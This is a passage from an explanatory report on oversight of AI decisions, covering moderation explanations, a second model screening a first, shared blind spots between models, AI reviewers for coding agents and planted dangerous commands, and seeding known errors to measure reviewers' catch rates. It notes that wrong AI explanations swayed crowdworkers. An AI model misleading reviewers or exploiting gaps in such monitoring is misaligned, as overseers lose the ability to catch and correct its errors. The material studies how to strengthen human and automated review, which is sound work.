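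The experiment tested better explanations than software could produce at the time. The best published model scored 53% on a measure of how well its explanations matched human ones, so the researchers used explanations people had written for an existing dataset. They made 10% of them wrong and attached another 10% to harmless posts. Current models can probably do better than the one from 2022, but they may also make more convincing mistakes. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations changed crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. The moderators in their own experiment resisted such explanations, perhaps because they had more experience.

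A saving of 7.4% can matter a great deal to a team near its limit. The 17 reviewers who receive 12,500 posts a day have 104 hours of daily work and 102 hours to do it in. The saving would cut the work to 96 hours, so the backlog would stop growing. But if volume rises by 30% a year, the added work will cancel the saving in less than four months.

In the more recent experiments described earlier, by Snyder and colleagues and at Yale, the time savings were also modest or depended on the situation. To save much more time, reviewers would probably have to skip part of the item, and the tool would then determine which parts they see.

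### Letting an AI model review first

An AI model can check every decision and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Unlike the deferral rules described earlier, this approach uses a separate model to look for errors, so it may catch some that the original system made with full confidence.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong. A second model flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions. Reviewers have 925 cases to check instead of 10,000, which at 30 seconds per case takes less than eight hours instead of 83. If they correct every error they see, 50 errors remain.

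This result holds only if the two models make unrelated mistakes. If neither can recognize a new slang word for an ethnic group, both will pass the posts that use it. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors are of this kind. The second model misses all of them and 10% of the others, so 230 errors remain instead of 50. Adding a third model that misses the same 200 would leave 203. Models trained on similar text, or on labels from the same reviewers, are likely to miss the same posts, and buying the second model from another company may not help much.

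Recent measurements show that a model can do most of the screening, but they provide less evidence about shared errors. In the Doctronic pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to doctors. ICT Health reports that clinicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. At these rates, doctors would receive 280 of every 1,000 requests, and clinicians would consider about 87 of those referrals inappropriate. Doctors would object to about 65 of the 720 renewals, or 22 using the figure from after a second doctor's review, and nobody would find those cases without checking the renewals themselves.

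The results for coding agents are stronger. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous ones than human testers did. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, code quality did not decline as AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Neither study shows how the AI reviewers would perform on languages or types of cases that are rare in their training data.

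Naito objects that an AI check must itself be checked, since a person who approves its results is vouching for something nobody has reviewed. This is true of any single decision, but people can estimate the overall error rate without repeating every check. In the example with shared errors, the second model passes 9,255 decisions, 230 of them wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about seven of those errors, and a reviewer who recognised the slang in one could search for the rest.

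Naito also objects that an increase in volume can outweigh better screening. If AI makes it easy to triple the number of applications to an agency, and better screening halves the share of harmful ones that get through, harmful approvals still rise by 50%. An organisation that uses the time saved to accept more work can end up with more errors than before.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

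Known mistakes planted in the queue, called seeded errors, can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which the override rate can't. For example, Claude Code users rarely stopped the dangerous commands that were planted. Without that test, their high approval rate could have meant that nearly all the commands were safe.

The results also give an estimate of how many real errors get through. Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors in a month and reviewers catch 40, or 80%. If they also found 120 real errors, there were probably about 150 in total, so they missed about 30. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 66% to 90%, and the number of missed errors from about 13 to 60. That is precise enough to tell whether a team has stopped looking, but not to judge individuals, because each of 17 reviewers would see only about three planted errors and could easily miss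 one through bad luck.

Reviewing 50 extra test items takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. Preparing them takes longer because they have to be realistic. Mistakes that are too obvious make reviewers look better than they are. Someone who knows the language has to write or collect them, since translated examples miss local insults.

Seeding errors can also change how well reviewers catch them. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, as the mammography experiment showed, so frequent seeding may keep reviewers alert. But a catch rate measured in a month with many planted errors will probably fall once the planting stops. Planting a small, steady number all year gives a more accurate rate.

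Reviewers who fear a penalty for missing a planted error may start rejecting anything doubtful. To detect this, the organisation can also plant correct decisions and count how many the reviewers wrongly reject. Together, the two kinds of planted decision supply both quantities in the formula for the net effect of review. The software must block every planted decision before it affects a real person. Otherwise, someone could lose a payment because a reviewer approved a fake refusal of benefits.
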